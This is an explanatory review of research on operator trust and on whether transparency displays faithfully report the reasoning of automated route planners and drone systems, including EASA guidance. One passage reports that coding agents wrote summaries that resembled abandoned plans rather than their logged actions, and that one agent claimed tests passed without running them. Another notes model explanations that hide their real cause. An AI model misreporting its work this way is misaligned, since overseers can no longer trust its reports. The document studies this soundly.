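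The study did not compare displays or measure how well anyone detected failures. It relied on five people reconstructing their own trust long after the flights, which is a weak basis for general conclusions, and most of its authors worked for Ribbit, the company developing the aircraft. It is most useful as evidence that the trust a person needs can change several times within one flight, which a questionnaire at the end would miss.

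### Drone studies from 2025 and 2026

In the drone collision-avoidance experiment by Jackson and colleagues, participants encountered enough errors to adapt to the kind their aid tended to make. The researchers made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, so the difference in behaviour was not simply due to false alarms attracting more attention. An operator who encounters one error a year cannot learn from experience whether the automation is more prone to misses or false alarms, and would have to learn this from a display or a training course.

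In the research described in Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), the aids that made errors were 70% reliable, and trust grew during the experiment only among people whose aid was perfect. Operators of very reliable aircraft will probably resemble that group for months at a time. Yamani called error rates of about 30% unrealistically high and described a follow-up on people's workload and readiness to intervene when they monitor highly reliable automation.

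Experience in crewed aircraft may also affect trust. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours of crewed flight rated drone systems as less trustworthy than the others did, although both groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general. Experienced pilots may know more about what can go wrong, or they may be judging drones by the standards of crewed aircraft. The survey measured only attitudes, so it cannot show whether the more sceptical operators would catch more errors or reject more good advice.

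When an operator controls several aircraft, trust in one can also affect trust in the others. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes research in which fighter pilots' trust in one part of a drone system influenced their trust in the whole. An operator of three aircraft might therefore start rejecting good diversions for two of them after the third makes a mistake. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, examine how the accuracy of recommendations affects trust among pilots who control several combat drones.

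None of these studies measured how often an operator supervising several aircraft catches a wrong proposal after a long run of correct ones. Researchers could start by giving pilots the landing-planner task with 35 correct recommendations, followed by one that leaves out a headwind. Half would have a plain display and half a transparent one. If the transparent display doubled detection from 34% to 68%, a study of about 60 pilots would have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

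## Whether the display reports the automation's actual reasoning

An explanation is faithful when it describes what produced the automation's output. A faithful explanation of bad advice includes the mistake, so a careful operator has a chance to catch it. If the automation fails to account for a headwind, for example, the trial is a fair test of a transparency display only if the omission is visible on the screen. Such an omission would have been visible in most experiments so far, as the overlooked rain was in the Australian task's bar graphs.

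Programmers can usually make a display report the automation's actual reasoning when the software follows written rules. This is much harder when the software has learned from examples, and using a language model to write the explanation adds another possible source of error.

### Written rules and learned planners

A rule-based route planner might discard every route through closed airspace, calculate the fuel for the rest and pick the quickest one that leaves a 30-minute reserve. The display can list these steps as the software carries them out. If the fuel calculation used a wind of zero, the list can show "Wind: 0 knots". The programmer still has to make sure that the display shows the data the planner used. If the planner reads an old wind file while the screen shows live data from the weather service, the operator will see a 30-knot headwind beside a fuel figure that ignores it, and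 will assume that the planner allowed for it.

A learned planner has no such list of steps. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small neural network to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The network received six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. It scored three actions (turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or keep straight on), and the aircraft took the highest-scoring one. The network computed these scores using more than 17,000 adjustable weights, which the training software set by trial and error, with penalties for entering the zone and rewards for reaching the target.

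Nobody could supervise an aircraft by reading 17,000 weights. Mehmeti and colleagues therefore added a bar chart of how strongly the top score would respond to a small change in each input:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here Q_max is the highest of the three scores and s is the input. The bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates were the tallest near the zone, and the bar for the distance to the target was the tallest later in the flight. This looks like a sensible account of an aircraft avoiding an obstacle and then heading for its destination.

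But the chart measures what affects the top score, and a factor can affect that score without affecting the choice. Suppose the score for turning left is 50 − 2d and the score for turning right is 48 − 2d, where d is the distance to the target in miles. Each extra mile lowers the top score by two points, so the chart would mark distance as important. But turning left scores two points higher at every distance, so distance has no effect on which way the aircraft turns.

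The no-fly zone in this task also stayed in the middle of the map. The network could have learned to fly a curve around that spot without learning what the zone's coordinates mean, in which case it would fly the same curve even if the zone moved. The tall bars don't rule this out. Mehmeti and colleagues call the chart a preliminary approach, and they did not test it with controllers or pilots.

### A diversion with the wrong reason attached

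Suppose a cargo company trains a route planner on several years of its own flights. On one route, crews nearly always went north around storms because military exercises closed the southern airspace on weekdays. The planner learned this pattern but not the reason for it. On a Sunday, when the southern airspace is open and there is a 30-knot headwind to the north, the planner still proposes going north. A separate program compares the proposal with the weather map and displays a plausible reason: "Diverting north because storm is moving south."

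The operator checks the radar. The storm is indeed moving south, but slowly enough that the southern route would stay clear. The explanation seems correct, so the operator accepts the diversion, and the aircraft lands with 15 minutes of fuel instead of the expected 45. The operator checked the explanation against independent data, as designers hope operators will. An operator who ignored the explanation would have done no worse, and might have used the time to check the wind.

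"Past flights on this route usually diverted north" would have been a much less convincing reason, and therefore a more useful one, because it would prompt the operator to ask why those flights diverted and whether the same reason applies on a Sunday.

An unfaithful explanation also makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example with 5% of the advice wrong, a $4 check with a good display saved $20 on average. If the explanation points away from the error and the chance of finding it falls from 80% to 5%, the same check saves only $1.25. The operator can't see this from the screen, because an unfaithful explanation can look as good as a faithful one.

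A display that misreports the planner's reasoning can also cause disuse. On another day, the storm might be moving north-east, and the screen might justify the northern route with a reason that the radar plainly contradicts, even though that route is better. The operator would then reject good advice because of a bad explanation. Over months, the operator would also learn the wrong lesson about when to trust the planner, becoming wary of it when storms move oddly but not on Sundays.

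An independent fuel check, like the one suggested earlier for blocking dangerous routes, would avoid some of this problem because it works whatever the planner's reasons were. For dangers that software can calculate, such a check is probably more useful than a better explanation. It helps less with facts that neither program has, such as a customer's change of plan. In those cases, the operator still needs to know what the planner took into account.

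### How controllers judged two agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers watch two agents run a simulated sector and comment aloud on what they saw. The agents' reasons were real but not always easy to follow. Both agents came from Project Bluebird, a British research project that includes the air traffic company NATS, and they issued clearances (instructions to change heading or altitude). One agent, Hawk, follows rules and doesn't plan beyond the next clearance. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient set of plans for all the aircraft together.

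The display highlighted the "relevant" traffic for a chosen aircraft, meaning the other aircraft that limited what the chosen one could safely do. Aircraft in the sector had to stay five nautical miles apart or 1,000 feet apart in height. A scrolling list showed recent clearances, and Falcon's display also drew its plans as lines on the map.

The highlighting let the controllers diagnose a mistake. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap would take 25 minutes to shrink by five miles. The instruction alone would only have seemed fussy, but the highlighting showed the controllers that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups, which they could keep in mind the next time it happened.

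This worked because Hawk's own rules determined which aircraft were relevant. If a separate program had estimated this instead, the controllers might have diagnosed a fault that Hawk didn't have and missed a real one.

Even when the display reported the automation's actual reasoning, the controllers could not always understand its decisions. They could not work out why Hawk kept steering one aircraft when they thought it should have returned the aircraft to its own navigation. Falcon was even harder to understand. It starts with the best plan for an aircraft entering the sector and finds the traffic that affects that plan. Then it finds the traffic that affects those aircraft, and so on, before working out all the plans jointly. An aircraft may therefore turn because of another that never comes near it. The controllers liked seeing whole plans, but one said of Falcon's display that "it is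 a lot to interpret". The difficulty came from the number of things Falcon weighed at once, since it isn't a learned system like the neural network above.

The controllers decided how much to trust the agents by judging them against their own practice of good controlling. One controller described building up "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards" an agent that repeatedly failed to sort out a pair of aircraft early. Controllers could also distrust an agent that was safe and easy to understand if they considered its way of controlling traffic poor. This demanding standard is probably a good defence against overtrust, but it could also lead to disuse, since an unfamiliar method isn't always worse.

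Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. They did not compare controllers with and without the highlighting or count how many bad clearances each group caught, so the study is better evidence of how experts use reasons than of how much the reasons help them catch bad clearances.

### Explanations in ordinary language

A language model can turn technical output into a few readable sentences and answer follow-up questions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people who review warnings of cyberattacks on drones. The warnings came from a classifier, a program trained to recognise attacks from network traffic and flight data.

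The 57 participants all had some experience of AI or machine learning. One third saw only the classifier's verdicts. Another third had a dashboard that showed how much each piece of data had contributed to a verdict and what would have changed it. The rest could ask a language model about the same information. Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts, of which the classifier had judged 14 correctly and six wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues included some wrong verdicts with high confidence and some correct ones with low confidence, so that participants could not simply follow the classifier's confidence.

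Participants answered before and after using their display, so the researchers could measure two kinds of reliance separately. The first is how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the classifier's right one. The second is how often people who began with a right answer kept it when the classifier was wrong.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
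| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, mostly by making people agree with the verdicts more often. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, about the same as the conversation group.

If each final answer simply accepted or rejected the verdict, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 76% of the correct verdicts and rejected about 30% of the wrong ones. The figures were about 93% and 30% with the dashboard, and about 93% and 20% with the conversation. Much as in the Australian experiments, explanations reduced disuse but left misuse unchanged or made it slightly worse.

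The evidence that conversation is worse than a dashboard is weaker. The published significance tests compare all three groups at once, and with about 19 people in each, the gap between 29% and 11% could well be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers are easier to accept without looking at the data, which fits the slightly higher usefulness ratings participants gave the conversation. They recommend making people compare the answer with a specific graph before confirming it.

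The conversation also had two steps at which it could become unfaithful. A statistical method first estimated how much each piece of data had contributed to the verdict, and the language model then described the result. Nguyen and colleagues set out a test for the first step. They take the data that the method ranks as most important, replace them with other realistic values, and see how far the classifier's score for its original verdict drops:

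Δ_k = original score − average score after replacing the top k items

If replacing the top two items cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.4, those items mattered. If the score only falls to 0.88, the ranking is probably wrong. Nguyen and colleagues average the drop from replacing the top one, two, three, four and five items, but they publish no result. The test would not cover the second step, because the language model could still misdescribe a good ranking.

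A developer could apply the same idea to the storm diversion by rerunning the planner with the storm standing still. If the planner still proposes diverting north, the storm's movement was not the deciding reason, and the display shouldn't present it as one. A changed proposal would show that the movement mattered, but it is weaker evidence than an unchanged one because other inputs may matter just as much.

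When a language model does a task and then explains it, the explanation may not match what the model did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents reported with what they had done. These agents write and test software, and the programs that run them log every action. Across 5,115 work sessions, the agent's final report referred to only 9.4% of its logged actions on average.

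That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A report that covered everything would have been as long as the log. It is more worrying that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan instead of the log (a correlation of .55). When an agent had stuck to its plan, its report tended to match the log. Some reports also included results that nothing in the log supported. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had searched through the test files but never run them.

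The 9.4% figure doesn't carry over to aircraft, because all the sessions involved coding. The measure of drift was also coarse, since it compared the order of six broad types of action, such as reading and writing files. A route planner that proposes one diversion has far less to report, but the finding could matter for an agent that manages a whole flight and writes its own summary. An operator might deal with another aircraft for 20 minutes and come back to read "Diverted north around storm as planned". If the aircraft had instead turned back, circled for ten minutes and then gone west, the operator would be wrong about both its position and its fuel. Aircraft already record where they have been, so a designer can build the summary from that record instead of having the agent write it.

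Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite research on shorter tasks in which language models' stated reasoning did not match how they had reached their answers. In one study, Turpin and others gave models example questions whose right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. The planner that goes north out of habit but gives the storm as its reason would be making the same kind of error.

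*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) also compares types of explanation, in a setting closer to flight. It uses a simulator to examine their effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. These are the right measures for choosing between explanations that are all faithful. A developer would still have to test faithfulness separately, since people may well prefer and trust an explanation that is wrong.

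### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out the most detailed expectations. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, distinguishes the explanations engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the system's users. The paper is non-binding guidance for developers who will later seek approval.

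The storm example closely matches one of EASA's examples of "human assistance", software that proposes the best diversion. Human assistance is the first of EASA's levels at which users need dedicated explanations. EASA's example of a much higher level is one person managing several uncrewed aircraft, where the software acts independently and the person steps in only when needed. At that level, the explanation has to support a decision to override.

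Its main objectives for such explanations are:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general level of trust |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Choose when explanations appear, and provide more on request |
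| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-19 | Warn the user when conditions make the system unsafe |

The useful suggestions under EXP-12 include stating the system's goals, the weight it gave each factor and the sources of its data. Listing the sources could reveal that the system used an old wind file. EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness, but Issue 02 doesn't say how a developer should demonstrate validity, although it does for most other objectives.

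The guidance on EXP-13 is more doubtful. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who distrust it may want more. This is probably right about what users ask for, but as a design rule it would give the shortest explanations to operators who already trust the planner too much.

In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 for comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the no-fly-zone network, and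 to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

Separate European guidance covers the design of drones for SAIL III operations, the third of six risk levels. The guidance encourages applicants to assess the human interface using principles that were still a proposal at the time, according to sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* (2024).

US rules focus on the state of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules for small drones limit a remote pilot to one aircraft at a time without a waiver, and set no standard for explaining automated decisions. The agency's 2022 airworthiness criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone, require the aircraft to send the ground all the information needed for continued safe flight, including the condition of its batteries and propulsion, flight data such as altitude and location, and the quality of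 its signals. Most of this is Level 1 information in the SAT model. An operator would see that the aircraft was heading north and how much charge it had left, but the criteria do not require the aircraft to report why it was heading north.

None of these European objectives or US criteria requires a developer to show that operators reject more wrong advice with a display than without it. EXP-12 comes nearest, because judging whether a decision is appropriate requires being able to recognise an inappropriate one. But a developer might try to satisfy it with favourable comments from pilots who had seen only good advice. EASA (2026) seems aware of the wider problem. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it warns that people may trust AI too much or too little and that a human in the loop is not enough by itself. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's role is realistic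 in normal and abnormal operations.

Developers could supply the missing evidence through an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Keane, Pepper and colleagues are building one for the simulated British airspace in which Project Bluebird trains and tests its agents (*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, 2026). A similar case for a route planner could claim that the reasons shown on its display drive its advice, and that operators catch more errors with the display. To test the first claim, the developer would change those reasons and record whether the advice changed. The second would need a trial with planted mistakes, including some that the planner's explanation does not reveal.
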